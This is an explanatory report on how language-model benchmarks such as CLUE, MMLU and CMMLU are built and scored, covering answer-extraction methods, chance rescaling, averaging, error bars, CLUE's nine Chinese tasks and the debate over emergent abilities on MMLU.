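# Chinese-language and multi-subject benchmarks for language models: CLUE, MMLU, C-Eval and CMMLU

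## How language-model benchmarks are built and scored

A language-model benchmark is a fixed set of questions or exercises with known answers, which researchers use to compare models. A benchmark suite collects several such tests and usually combines the results into one average. This report covers five suites: CLUE (2020), a set of Chinese language tasks; MMLU (2020), an English test covering dozens of school and professional subjects; and MMCU, C-Eval and CMMLU (all 2023), three Chinese tests similar to MMLU. Results are usually quoted as a single percentage. This score depends on the model and the questions, but also on how the testers presented the questions, determined which option the model had chosen, and averaged the results.

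### Models and their sizes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given an input (the prompt), it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, as explained in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and ran a public ranking of them. To write a sentence, software picks a token, often the most probable one, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again.

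The usual measure of a model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers set during training. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all on the same quantity of text.

GPT-3 was a base model, trained only to predict text. A base model may continue an exam question with the answer or with another exam question, since both occur in real documents. Developers turn a base model into an instruction-tuned model, such as ChatGPT, by training it further to follow requests, often using human ratings of its replies.

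### From training on each task to asking directly

Older benchmark suites included training data as well as tests. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing English tasks, such as judging whether a film review is favourable or whether one sentence follows from another. Each task had its own training set, ranging from 634 to 393,000 examples. Developers typically fine-tuned a model, adjusting its parameters on the labelled examples, before running it on the test. They then uploaded its answers to a website that ranked systems by average task score.

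GLUE remained difficult for models for about a year. By July 2019, the best system scored 88.4, above the estimated 87.1 for non-expert humans. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) responded in *SuperGLUE* with eight harder tasks, two kept from GLUE and the others chosen from about 30 proposals. They wanted tasks that most college-educated English speakers could solve, so they excluded any that needed specialist knowledge, such as those using medical notes. Models reached roughly human level on SuperGLUE about a year later. Benchmarks like these are called saturated, because the best models score so high and so close together that the tests no longer separate them.

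Brown and colleagues objected to fine-tuning itself. It requires collecting thousands of labelled examples for every new task. A large model trained on a narrow dataset can also pick up accidental regularities in it, so that its score exaggerates its ability at the underlying task. People, by contrast, can usually learn a new task from a short instruction or a couple of examples.

Their alternative was to put the task into the prompt and leave the model's parameters unchanged. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction and the question, while a few-shot prompt adds solved examples, typically 10 to 100 in the GPT-3 experiments and five in most later multi-subject tests. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the largest GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot and 71.2% few-shot, while a fine-tuned model with 11 billion parameters scored 50.1%. But on Natural Questions, another knowledge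 test, the same fine-tuned model beat few-shot GPT-3 by 34.5% to 29.9%.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which tests models only with zero-shot and few-shot questions to measure knowledge acquired during pretraining. Models had by then processed huge amounts of specialised text, but GLUE and SuperGLUE tested little of what it contained. A persistent concern with MMLU's approach is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, which can happen when both the test and the training data come from the internet.

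The number of examples in the prompt affects the score. The largest GPT-3 model scored about 37.7% on MMLU with no examples and 43.9% with up to five. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *CMMLU* that a single example raised the scores of base models but lowered those of instruction-tuned ones. They suspect that examples show a base model what the task is, while a tuned model can already follow the instruction and the examples are unlike its tuning data.

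### Three ways to read a multiple-choice answer

A multiple-choice prompt usually gives the question, four options labelled A to D, and the word "Answer:". The tester decides what counts as the model's answer.

The original MMLU code compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token, ignores the rest of the vocabulary and takes the most probable of the four as the model's answer. This is quick and always yields an answer, but it can credit a model for an answer it would not have written. In an example from Hugging Face, a model's most probable next token was "Zygote", yet it earned the point because the correct letter ranked first among the four. The method made sense for base models. *Look at the Text* (2024) recounts that they followed instructions so poorly that their free text was often uninterpretable, so ranking the options was the practical way to get a prediction.

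A tester can instead compare the options as whole texts, for example "C. The second pharyngeal arch". The probability of such a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given what precedes it. In practice, software adds the logarithms of these probabilities. Each extra token lowers the probability of the whole text, which puts long options at a disadvantage, so testers often average over the tokens. Brown and colleagues did this for most of their multiple-choice tasks. For a few, they divided by the probability of the same option after a generic prompt without the question, to correct for phrases that are common in any context. According to Li and colleagues, scoring whole options takes about four times as much computation as comparing letters, since each option needs its own run.

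The remaining method is to let the model write its answer and then extract its choice with a rule that recognises phrases like "the answer is C". This works for commercial models whose owners do not reveal token probabilities, and it is the closest to ordinary use. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) used a strict form of this method, in which the model must generate the letter itself.

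The scoring method can change a model's score considerably. When Hugging Face ran the same MMLU questions through different scoring programs, LLaMA-65B, a base model from Meta, got 63.6% when its answer was taken to be the most probable letter and 48.8% when it was taken to be the most probable full option. With the same change in method, GPT-NeoX-20B, a weaker model, rose from 26.2% to 33.3%. Because the shift varies in both size and direction, no fixed correction can convert one kind of score into the other.

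An instruction-tuned model's most probable letter can also differ from the answer it writes, for example when its reply opens with "Sure" or a refusal. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the two answers on MMLU for six tuned models, zero-shot and with the options in ten different orders. For Llama2-7b-Chat, the two answers differed on 51.4% of questions, and accuracy was 41.0% by written answer but 34.9% by letter probability. For the more capable Mixtral 8x7b, they differed on 9.0% of questions, and the two accuracies were almost equal.

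Li and colleagues found the opposite on CMMLU, where all six tuned models they compared scored higher with letter probability than with free text. Much of the conflict probably comes from how each team extracted answers from the models' text. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to do this, while Li and colleagues used search rules written around the replies of two particular models. The gap between Li and colleagues' two methods tended to be wider where the rules more often found no answer. A low free-text score can therefore result from either a model's lack of knowledge or poor search rules.

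The problem has grown with reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer. The first token of such a reply doesn't contain the answer, so comparing letters at that point is useless. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied five extraction rules to the MMLU output of five reasoning models, and the ranking changed with the rule. Even with the best rule for each model, Qwen3-14B (83.8%) scored higher than the larger Qwen3-32B (82.1%). The researchers then fed each model its own reasoning again, followed by "Answer:", and read the result. This reversed the order, with Qwen3-32B at 87.1% and Qwen3-14B at 85.0%. The extra step requires a second run, and it sometimes produces a different answer from the one the model first gave.

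### The chance score

Blind guessing among four options, one of them right, gives an expected accuracy of 25%. This is the chance score, and it makes raw accuracies look better than they are. A common remedy is to rescale, so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect paper stays at 1:

rescaled score = (p − 0.25) / 0.75

where p is the accuracy. For GPT-3's 43.9% this gives 0.189 / 0.75, or about 25%. (That the result resembles the chance score is a coincidence.)

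The formula assumes that a model reliably answers a share k of the questions correctly and picks at random on the rest. Its accuracy is then p = k + 0.25 × (1 − k), and solving for k gives the rescaled score. Under this assumption, GPT-3 reliably answered a quarter of the MMLU questions correctly and guessed on the other three quarters.

Real models may not behave like that. A model that could always rule out two of the four options, but had to guess between the other two, would score 50% on average. That rescales to 33%, even though the model guessed on every question. A model that tends to pick plausible wrong options can score below 25%, which rescales to a negative number. Models can also favor a particular answer letter. When Wang, Ma and colleagues gave Llama2-70b-Chat opinion-survey questions after a sample question answered "C", "C" was its most probable letter about 85% of the time.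 On an exam, a model that always picks the same letter scores that letter's share of the answer key, which is 25% only if the key is balanced. It is therefore safest to read the rescaled score as a position between blind guessing and full marks, not as the share of questions a model can answer without guessing.

Rescaling cannot change the order of models within one four-option suite, because it stretches every gap by the same factor. It can when someone averages tests with different chance scores. In *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, Hugging Face imagines model A with 0 on a written test and 52 on a two-option test, and model B with 10 and 40. A has the higher raw average, 26 to 25. But A's 52 is barely above the chance score of 50, and rescales to 4. If B's below-chance 40 counts as zero, B leads by 5 to 2. Without that floor at zero, B's 40 becomes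 −20 and A stays ahead.

### Two kinds of average

Suppose a suite has two subjects, and a model correctly answers 90% of the 100 questions in the first and 50% of the 900 in the second. There are two correct ways to average these results. The subject average, which gives each subject equal weight, is (90 + 50) / 2 = 70%. The pooled average, which gives each question equal weight, is (90 + 450) / 1,000 = 54%.

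GLUE weights its nine tasks equally. One task held 391,000 test items, over nine tenths of the total, and another held 146, so pooling the items would have produced a figure close to the score on the largest task. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues also weighted tasks equally in SuperGLUE, explaining that they lacked a fair criterion for weighting them differently.

The multi-subject suites are less lopsided, but they do not all average scores the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues computed MMLU accuracy over all questions together, while Li and colleagues reported subject averages for CMMLU. CMMLU has 411 questions on jurisprudence and 105 on college mathematics. Its subject average weights the two subjects equally, so each mathematics question counts nearly four times as much as each jurisprudence question. Pooling the questions would give jurisprudence nearly four times the total weight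 of mathematics, which would raise the score of a model that is good at law and bad at mathematics.

### How certain a score is

A test contains only some of the questions that its makers could have asked, and another selection would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard way to estimate how different. For right-or-wrong questions the standard error is

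√(p(1 − p) / n)

where n is the number of questions. About 95% of the time, the range from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it will contain the accuracy that the model would have on an unlimited supply of similar questions.

If a model scores 50% on 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.25 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%. On 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.5 points and the interval runs from about 49% to 51%, so a hundred times as many questions makes the score ten times as precise. MMLU has 14,079 test questions, but some of its 57 subjects have only about 100, so the scores for those subjects are much less precise than the overall score. About three of the 57 subject intervals should miss the true value by chance, and a reader who picks out a model's most unusual subject score may well be picking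 one of them.

Comparing two models is harder still. If both score near 50% on 100 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the gap must reach roughly 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. When both models took the same test, Miller recommends comparing them question by question. Models tend to miss the same questions, and this method removes the variation due to that shared difficulty. If the correlation between their scores on each question is 0.5, the gap needed falls to about 10 points.

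The simple standard-error formula assumes that the questions are independent draws. When several questions are about the same passage, a model that misreads it may get them all wrong, and the formula underestimates the error. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the correct standard error was about three times the simple one. Exam questions that share a source or a narrow topic may have the same problem to a lesser degree.

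The standard error measures only the uncertainty that comes from which questions happened to be sampled. For LLaMA-65B's score of 63.6% on a test as long as MMLU, it is 0.4 percentage points, but scoring the model on the full text of each answer option changed its result by almost 15 points.

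## CLUE: nine Chinese language tasks (2020)

GLUE and SuperGLUE tested models only in English. *CLUE* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2020) applied the same method to Chinese, with nine language tasks and an average that weights each task equally. The best model averaged 74.9, about 10 points below the human score of 85.1. The results suggested that larger models do better, but that training data and method can make up for size. Several of these comparisons depend on a single task with only 290 test questions.

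### Original Chinese instead of translated English

Xu and colleagues wanted text written in Chinese, even though translating an English suite would have been quicker, because the two languages differ in ways that affect language models. One criterion was that tasks should, where possible, test features particular to Chinese, such as its four-character idioms. A translated English test would give little opportunity for that.

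Chinese also has no spaces between words, so a technique that works for English may not work for Chinese. XLNet-mid, a model tested on CLUE, splits text into tokens with a tool commonly used for English. On a task of marking an exact phrase in a passage, it scored 66.5%, against 69.7% for the smaller BERT-base. XLNet-mid beat BERT-base on four of the other eight tasks, so the weakness was not general.

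The first version of CLUE included CMNLI, an inference task with 392,000 training pairs machine-translated from English. The task is listed on the project's 2020 page, a copy of which is kept by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. In the published suite, the team replaced CMNLI with OCNLI, which has 50,000 training pairs originally written in Chinese.

### The nine tasks

Seven tasks came from existing datasets, and the team built the other two, CSL and CLUEWSC2020.

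Three tasks use a single text. In TNEWS, the model assigns a news headline to one of 15 categories, and in IFLYTEK it assigns an app to one of 119 categories based on its description. In CLUEWSC2020, the model decides whether a pronoun and a noun refer to the same thing, in sentences from 36 contemporary literary works. In one item, a phone beside a pillow rings, and the narrator is surprised that "it" is ringing because the phone company had cut off the service. The correct answer is that "it" refers to the phone. If the item paired "it" with the pillow instead, the answer would be no.

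Another three tasks use pairs of texts. In AFQMC, the model decides whether two customer-service questions mean the same thing. In CSL, it reads the abstract of a research paper with some keywords and decides whether all of them are the paper's own. In the false items, the team replaced one real keyword with another term from the abstract. In OCNLI, the model decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In one pair, the first sentence states that not only China and Japan but all of East Asian culture is deeply influenced by power, and the second states that more than two East Asian countries have this trait. The correct label is "entailment", meaning the second follows from the first.

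The last three tasks test reading. In CMRC 2018, the model answers questions on Wikipedia paragraphs by marking the exact words that answer them. C³ takes multiple-choice questions from exams for language learners. ChID removes idioms from passages and offers ten candidates for each blank. In a shortened example, a newspaper warns the Chinese Basketball Association against a mistake in reforming the league. The correct idiom means putting the trivial before the essential, and the other candidates include idioms for chasing quick gains and for overdoing things. All three fit the grammar and describe mistakes a reformer might make, so the choice depends on knowing the idioms and reading the rest of the passage.

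### Fine-tuning a model for each task

Most of the nine models that Xu and colleagues tested were versions of BERT, which Google researchers had introduced for English and other languages. BERT learns by filling in hidden tokens using the text on both sides, whereas GPT-3 learns by predicting the next token. For each token, BERT produces a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. Developers fine-tune a separate copy of the pretrained model for each of the nine tasks, adding a small output layer that converts these numbers into an answer.

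Su Jianlin (2021), in *bert4keras in Hand, Baseline I Have*, describes how this works in practice. For classification and sentence-pair tasks, the output layer picks a label. For the pronoun task, the developer first marks the pronoun and the noun with special symbols. For CMRC 2018, the model predicts where the answer starts and ends. For C³, it scores each option separately with the passage and the question, then picks the one with the highest score. ChID works similarly but needs ten runs per blank. Blanks that share a list of candidates never share an answer, so software can search for the best overall assignment without repeats. This raises accuracy by about 6% over choosing the best idiom for each blank separately.

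Such details can matter as much as the choice of model. Su's code raised BERT-base's score from 80.4% to 84.0% on CSL and from 82.0% to 85.1% on ChID, but lowered it from 64.5% to 61.3% on C³. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned each model three times per task and reported the test score of the run that did best on separate development questions.

### Size, data and masking

The table gives the published scores, in per cent, for people and for three models with about 4 million, 108 million and 330 million parameters.

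| Task | ALBERT-tiny | BERT-base | RoBERTa-wwm-ext-large | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNEWS (headlines) | 53.35 | 56.58 | 58.61 | 71.0 |
| IFLYTEK (apps) | 48.71 | 60.29 | 62.98 | 66.0 |
| CLUEWSC2020 (pronouns) | 63.38 | 63.45 | 81.38 | 98.0 |
| AFQMC (same question?) | 69.92 | 73.70 | 76.55 | 81.0 |
| CSL (keywords) | 74.56 | 80.36 | 82.13 | 84.0 |
| OCNLI (inference) | 65.12 | 72.20 | 78.20 | 90.3 |
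| CMRC 2018 (exact phrase) | 53.68 | 69.72 | 76.58 | 92.4 |
| ChID (idioms) | 43.53 | 82.04 | 85.37 | 87.1 |
| C³ (reading exams) | 31.86 | 64.50 | 72.32 | 96.0 |
| Average | 56.01 | 69.20 | 74.90 | 85.09 |

The average score rises with model size, but the gain varies by task. ALBERT-tiny scores only slightly below BERT-base on the pronoun task, about 6 points below it on keywords and 38.5 points below it on idioms. Xu and colleagues conclude that small models' scores drop most on tasks that require understanding a longer text.

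ALBERT-tiny's C³ score exaggerates this. It is 31.9% in the paper, not far above guessing, but 50.3% on the early project page. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters, was 0.00002 in the paper and 0.00005 on the project page. The low score therefore probably reflects poor training settings more than the limits of a small model. With the higher score, ALBERT-tiny's average would be 58.1.

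The team also used ALBERT-tiny to make two tasks, TNEWS and IFLYTEK, harder. They split the data into four parts, trained ALBERT-tiny on three and used it to find and remove easy examples in the fourth. This may have lowered ALBERT-tiny's scores on these tasks, because the remaining examples are ones it tended to get wrong. But it can't explain why ALBERT-tiny's average is below BERT-base's, because the gap grows from 13.2 to 14.8 points when these two tasks are excluded.

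Comparing models of the same family tests the effect of size more cleanly. The project page lists five ALBERT models, with 4, 12, 18, 60 and 235 million parameters. On idioms they scored 43.5%, 71.8%, 74.2%, 80.6% and 83.2%, with most of the gain between the two smallest models. On C³ the scores rose more steadily, from 50.3% to 73.3%. On pronouns they were 58.5%, 64.3%, 62.2%, 64.3% and 61.5%, with no clear trend.

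Xu and colleagues also credit larger training sets and whole-word masking. Chinese BERT's training usually hides single characters, but many Chinese words have two or more, so the model can often guess a hidden character from the rest of the word. Whole-word masking hides all of a word's characters together. In model names, "wwm-ext" stands for whole-word masking and extended training data.

RoBERTa-wwm-ext-base averages 71.2 and RoBERTa-large 71.0, although the large model has three times as many parameters. The paper lists whole-word masking for both models and similar amounts of training text (5.4 billion tokens for the base model and 5 billion for the large one), so the base model's higher average is weak evidence that either factor helps. Its lead comes entirely from the pronoun task, where it scored 72.1% against 62.4%. RoBERTa-large averages 72.1 on the other eight tasks, against 71.1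 for the base model. It was also at a disadvantage on C³ because its developers trained it on 256-token passages, half the length used for the other models.

BERT-base and BERT-wwm-ext-base are a better pair to compare because they have the same design and size. BERT-wwm-ext-base was trained with whole-word masking and on 5.4 billion tokens instead of 0.4 billion. Excluding the pronoun task, it averages 71.3, compared with 69.9 for BERT-base, and its largest gains are on C³ and CMRC 2018. The extra data and whole-word masking together seem to help, but this comparison can't separate their effects.

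### What 290 pronoun questions can show

The pronoun task also accounts for most of the top model's lead. RoBERTa-wwm-ext-large averages 74.9 across all nine tasks, compared with 72.5 for the second-best model, ALBERT-xxlarge. Without the pronoun task, the averages are 74.1 and 73.9.

Seven of the nine models scored between 61.0% and 63.5% on the pronoun task. With 290 questions, the standard error is about 2.8 points, so these scores are too close to rank. They also may not reflect any understanding of pronouns. BERT-base's 63.45% is 184 correct answers out of 290, and a program that always gave the same answer would get exactly this score if that answer were correct for 184 questions.

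Xu and colleagues do not report how many answers are yes and how many are no, so this remains a suspicion, but results on similar tests make it plausible. *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations* (2020) reports that SuperGLUE's official BERT baseline scored 64% on the English version, exactly what a model would score by always giving the more common answer. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Rule-Based Heuristics in Solving Russian SuperGLUE Tasks* (2021) found the same match on the Russian version, where several models scored 66.9%. The seven CLUE scores are close but not identical, so the models cannot all have given the same answer to every question. Still, the tie between ALBERT-tiny and BERT-base is weak evidence that resolving pronouns doesn't require a large model. More likely, neither model had learned the task well.

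The scores may not come from the same test. ALBERT-xxlarge's published score of 61.54% is impossible with 290 questions, since 178 right answers give 61.38% and 179 give 61.72%. The same score appears on the early project page, and the team may have carried it over from an older set of questions. Su reports that the team later replaced the test questions, after which BERT-base scored about 74%. The test file that Hugging Face distributes has 2,574 questions.

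Comparing scores from different versions of a test can falsely suggest progress. Li and Zhao (2020), in *BURT*, gave BERT extra pretraining and reported that its CLUE average rose from 69.3 to 69.5. Its pronoun score rose from 62.0% to 70.7%, while seven of the other eight scores fell slightly. The 62.0% matches the score on the early project page. If Li and Zhao tested their own model on the newer version, some or all of the gain came from the change of questions.

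### The gap between models and people

The gap between the best model and people averages 10 points but varies widely by task. It is under 2 points on ChID and CSL, 3 to 5 on IFLYTEK and AFQMC, about 12 on TNEWS and OCNLI, 16 to 17 on CMRC 2018 and CLUEWSC2020, and about 24 on C³. The last three tasks account for about three fifths of the total gap across the nine tasks.

For OCNLI, CMRC 2018, ChID and C³, Xu and colleagues used the human scores published with the datasets. For the other five tasks, they recruited three annotators, who practised on 30 to 50 questions, checked their answers against the key and discussed their mistakes. The annotators then labelled 100 test questions, and their majority vote was used as the human score. A majority vote tends to be more accurate than a typical annotator. On TNEWS, for example, the three annotators scored 57%, 66% and 73%, while their vote scored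 71%. Using the annotators' average score instead of the vote on these five tasks would lower the overall human score to about 83.1 and shrink the gap to about 8 points.

With a sample of 100 questions, the human scores are also uncertain by 7 to 9 points either way on most of these tasks, so the small gaps on CSL, AFQMC and IFLYTEK could be zero. On CSL, Su's version of RoBERTa-wwm-ext-base reached 85.3%, above the human score of 84.0%. People find this task hard because the false keywords are technical terms from the same abstract, and a reader outside the field can't easily rule them out.

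Headlines are hard because some fit more than one category, but the answer key accepts only one. A headline about a technology company's shares, for example, fits both finance and technology. App descriptions have the same problem. One published example begins by calling the game *Heroes of Steel* a role-playing game, but it is labelled "Strategy". The filtering with ALBERT-tiny may have made this worse, because removing the questions that a small model gets right leaves a larger share of ambiguous or mislabelled ones. On such questions, a model may score higher because it has learned how the dataset was labelled, without understanding headlines any better.

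### The linguists' diagnostic set

CLUE also includes 514 sentence pairs that linguists wrote to test nine aspects of language and logic. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on OCNLI and tested them on these pairs without further training. RoBERTa-wwm-ext-large got 61.5% right, well below the 78.2% it scored on OCNLI's own test questions. XLNet-mid got 54.7% and BERT-base 53.5%.

The best model did worst on monotonicity, which concerns what follows when a broader or narrower term replaces a word. For example, "some students sing in the shower room" does not imply that some female students do, although the reverse inference is valid. With only 60 pairs in this category, the model's score of 43.3% is not clearly above the score of about 33% expected from guessing among three labels.

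In one example from the vocabulary category, the first sentence says that Xiaohong is sad (难过), and the second says that Xiaohong is ugly (难看). Neither implies the other, but BERT-base and XLNet-mid predicted that the second follows from the first. The Chinese sentences differ only in their last character, and Xu and colleagues suspect that the models relied on this overlap, a shortcut that other researchers had found in English models. RoBERTa-wwm-ext-large got this pair right.

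### Later suites and later scores

The CLUE team's follow-up, *FewCLUE* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2021), kept six of the CLUE tasks, added three and cut the training data to 32 examples for most tasks. Because results varied considerably with the examples chosen, the team provided several small training sets per task. They also tested methods that turn a task into filling in a blank, which resembles BERT's pretraining. For instance, after a review of a phone case, the model completes "I think it's ___ good" with "very" or "not".

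With so little data, ordinary fine-tuning worked poorly. RoBERTa averaged 44.1 after fine-tuning and 44.6 with no training examples. The best method, which learns the wording of the prompt instead of using a hand-written one, reached 59.9, compared with 82.5 for people. On the pronoun task, no method scored above 59%, while people scored 98%.

*SuperCLUE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) dropped training and tested chatbots in three ways. Users cast 9,900 votes on anonymous pairs of replies. GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 600 open questions with ChatGPT's answers. The models also answered multiple-choice versions of 300 of the open questions. Seven of the eight models from Chinese developers scored between 55.7% and 60.7% on multiple choice, too close to separate with so few questions. On the open questions, the same seven matched or beat ChatGPT between 22% and 58% of the time. RWKV-world-7B,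 which was not one of the seven, scored 19.7% on multiple choice, which is below chance. But users judged its replies at least as good as the competing ones 80% of the time, which put it ahead of two models with much higher multiple-choice scores.

Developers continued to report results on individual CLUE tasks, usually zero-shot. According to *PanGu-Σ* (2023), three large Chinese models scored 75.0%, 81.1% and 85.2% on the pronoun task's development questions without fine-tuning. The same models scored 73.8% to 79.8% on IFLYTEK, well above CLUE's human score of 66%, but the figures are not comparable if the models chose from fewer than the original 119 categories, as they may have. *CLEVA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) took a broader approach, combining existing Chinese datasets with new ones and using about four prompts for each test, since a model's score can change with the wording.

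By 2025, CLUE scores had become rare for leading models, though some were still tested on its pronoun task. LLM Stats' *CLUEWSC* page lists three models: Kimi-k1.5 at 91.4%, DeepSeek-V3 at 90.9% and ERNIE 4.5 at 48.6%.

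## MMLU: 57 subjects in English (2020)

MMLU appeared in the same year as CLUE and consists of exam questions in 57 subjects, many of which take years to study. The three smaller GPT-3 models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested scored about 25%, the same as random guessing, while the largest scored 43.9%. Researchers have argued ever since about whether this jump shows an ability that appears suddenly in large models. Later experiments suggest that smaller models had some of the knowledge but could not yet use it to choose the letter of the right option.

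### Gathering the questions

Graduate and undergraduate students collected 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources. Many are practice questions for real exams, including the Graduate Record Examination, which American universities use to select postgraduate students, and the US Medical Licensing Examination. Others come from undergraduate courses or were written for readers of Oxford University Press books. Every question is multiple choice with four options. Hendrycks and colleagues preferred this format to judging text that models write, which some researchers had proposed, because free text is hard to score and has no standard measure of quality.

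The subjects fall into four groups: humanities, social sciences, STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and "other", which includes medicine and business. Some fields appear at several levels. High School Psychology has questions like those on Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils can take for college credit, while Professional Psychology uses practice questions for an exam that psychologists take to enter the profession. The levels are named for the source of the questions and are only a rough guide to difficulty.

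In one Professional Law question, a salesman ignores a "no salesmen" sign, drives towards a house and is injured by an explosive charge buried in the driveway. The model must choose whether he can recover damages from the owner. Each option combines a yes or no with a reason or a condition, such as that the owner reasonably feared intruders, so answering correctly requires the legal rule that decides the case, not just a general sense of who was at fault.

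Five questions per subject serve as the solved examples in few-shot prompts. Another 1,540 are for choosing settings, and 14,079 form the test, with at least 100 in every subject. The team provided no large training set because they argued that models should learn a subject such as law from ordinary text, much as people learn it by reading and listening. Fewer than 5,000 questions from the American bar exam were available, too few to teach all of law.

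### Crowd workers and estimated experts

Non-specialist workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, scored 34.5%, only 9.5 points above chance. This mainly shows that people can't answer most of these questions from general knowledge.

The expert figure of 89.8% is an estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues based it on 95th-percentile scores from the exams behind the questions where these were available, and made an educated guess where they weren't. The 95th-percentile score is around 87% on the US Medical Licensing Examination, which supplies the Professional Medicine questions.

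The estimate therefore describes a team of excellent candidates, each sitting the exam in their own field. A single person would be very unlikely to reach it. The estimate also assumes that free practice questions are as hard as the real exams. Some of the inputs are guesses, so the decimal place suggests too much precision, and errors in MMLU's answer key lower the score a perfect expert could get. A model that scores 90% has passed a rough estimate, which is a weaker result than beating a group of experts who took the same test.

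### GPT-3 and UnifiedQA by size

Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 with five solved examples per subject. They also tested UnifiedQA, a model fine-tuned on earlier question-answering datasets. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Parameters | Humanities | Social sciences | STEM | Other | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Small | 2.7 billion | 24.4 | 30.9 | 26.0 | 24.1 | 25.9 |
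| GPT-3 Medium | 6.7 billion | 26.1 | 21.6 | 25.6 | 25.5 | 24.9 |
| GPT-3 Large | 13 billion | 27.1 | 25.6 | 24.3 | 26.5 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3 X-Large | 175 billion | 40.8 | 50.4 | 36.7 | 48.8 | 43.9 |
| UnifiedQA | 60 million | – | – | – | – | 29.3 |
| UnifiedQA | 3 billion | – | – | – | – | 43.7 |
| UnifiedQA | 11 billion | 45.6 | 56.6 | 40.2 | 54.6 | 48.9 |

The three smaller GPT-3 models all scored within about a point of guessing, with no upward trend among them. This was unusual, because on SuperGLUE and on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, small GPT-3 models already scored well above chance, and accuracy rose more steadily with size.

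The social-science scores suggest that the small models were not guessing at random, which would give about 25%. The smallest model scored 30.9% and the next one 21.6%. The group's 12 subjects have at least 1,200 questions in total, so the standard error is at most about 1.3 points, and chance is unlikely to explain either score. More knowledge can't explain why the smaller model did better. A likelier cause is that each model chose certain answer letters more often, and the smallest model's letters happened to be common in the answer key while the next model's were rare.

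The model sizes in the table are uncertain. The team used four GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered online as Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci, and assumed they had the sizes listed. But *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) lists the four models on offer in March 2023 as having 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. If these were the same models, the largest one at chance level had 6.7 billion parameters, and the next one up was 26 times as large, not 13. Either way, the GPT-3 results leave a wide range of sizes untested, and accuracy may have risen gradually within it.

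UnifiedQA shows no such jump. Its smallest version, with 60 million parameters, beat GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter version, and its 3-billion-parameter version almost matched GPT-3's largest. Other small models also scored above chance after fine-tuning on UnifiedQA's data and MMLU's own non-test questions. RoBERTa-base (125 million parameters) scored 27.9%, ALBERT-xxlarge (223 million) 27.1% and GPT-2 (1.5 billion) 32.4%. The standard error is 0.4 points, so even the lowest of these scores is clearly above chance. A model fine-tuned to answer questions therefore didn't need tens of billions of parameters to score above chance on MMLU.

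UnifiedQA's lead over GPT-3 can't be attributed to fine-tuning alone. UnifiedQA is built on T5, a Google model with a different design and different training text from GPT-3. The scoring also differs, since UnifiedQA writes its answer as text and the scoring program picks the option that shares the most tokens with it, while GPT-3's answer is its most probable letter. UnifiedQA is also sensitive to format, and leaving out a marker that ends the input lowered its score by several points.

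### The case for a sudden ability

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) made MMLU a standard example of emergence. The paper calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend among the smaller models. Accuracy stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance.

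"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) measures scale mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. It covers GPT-3 and two model families from DeepMind, Gopher and Chinchilla. In all three, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer (around 10 billion parameters) did no better than guessing on MMLU, and models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better. Chinchilla reached that level with 70 billion parameters and Gopher with 280 billion, using similar amounts of compute, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to where the rise occurs.

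Wei and colleagues treated the threshold as something that could change. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, a 62-billion-parameter Google model scored above chance where models with 137 and 175 billion parameters did not, which may be due to better training data or a better design. A year later, a smaller model also beat a larger one on MMLU, when Meta's LLaMA-13B outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Meta had trained it with less compute than GPT-3 but on more text.

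They also considered whether all-or-nothing scoring causes the jumps. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the probability that models assigned to the correct answer rose with model size while accuracy stayed flat. But they considered this an incomplete explanation, partly because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where answers can't be partly right.

### Is the jump a product of the scoring?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo developed the scoring explanation in detail. Suppose that a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows:

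loss = (N / c)^α, with c positive and α negative

The probability of getting one token right is then p = exp(−loss), which also rises smoothly. If an answer has L tokens and earns credit only when all of them are right, accuracy is roughly p^L. For a five-token answer, raising p in equal steps from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises accuracy from 3% to 17% to 59%, which can make steady improvement look sudden.

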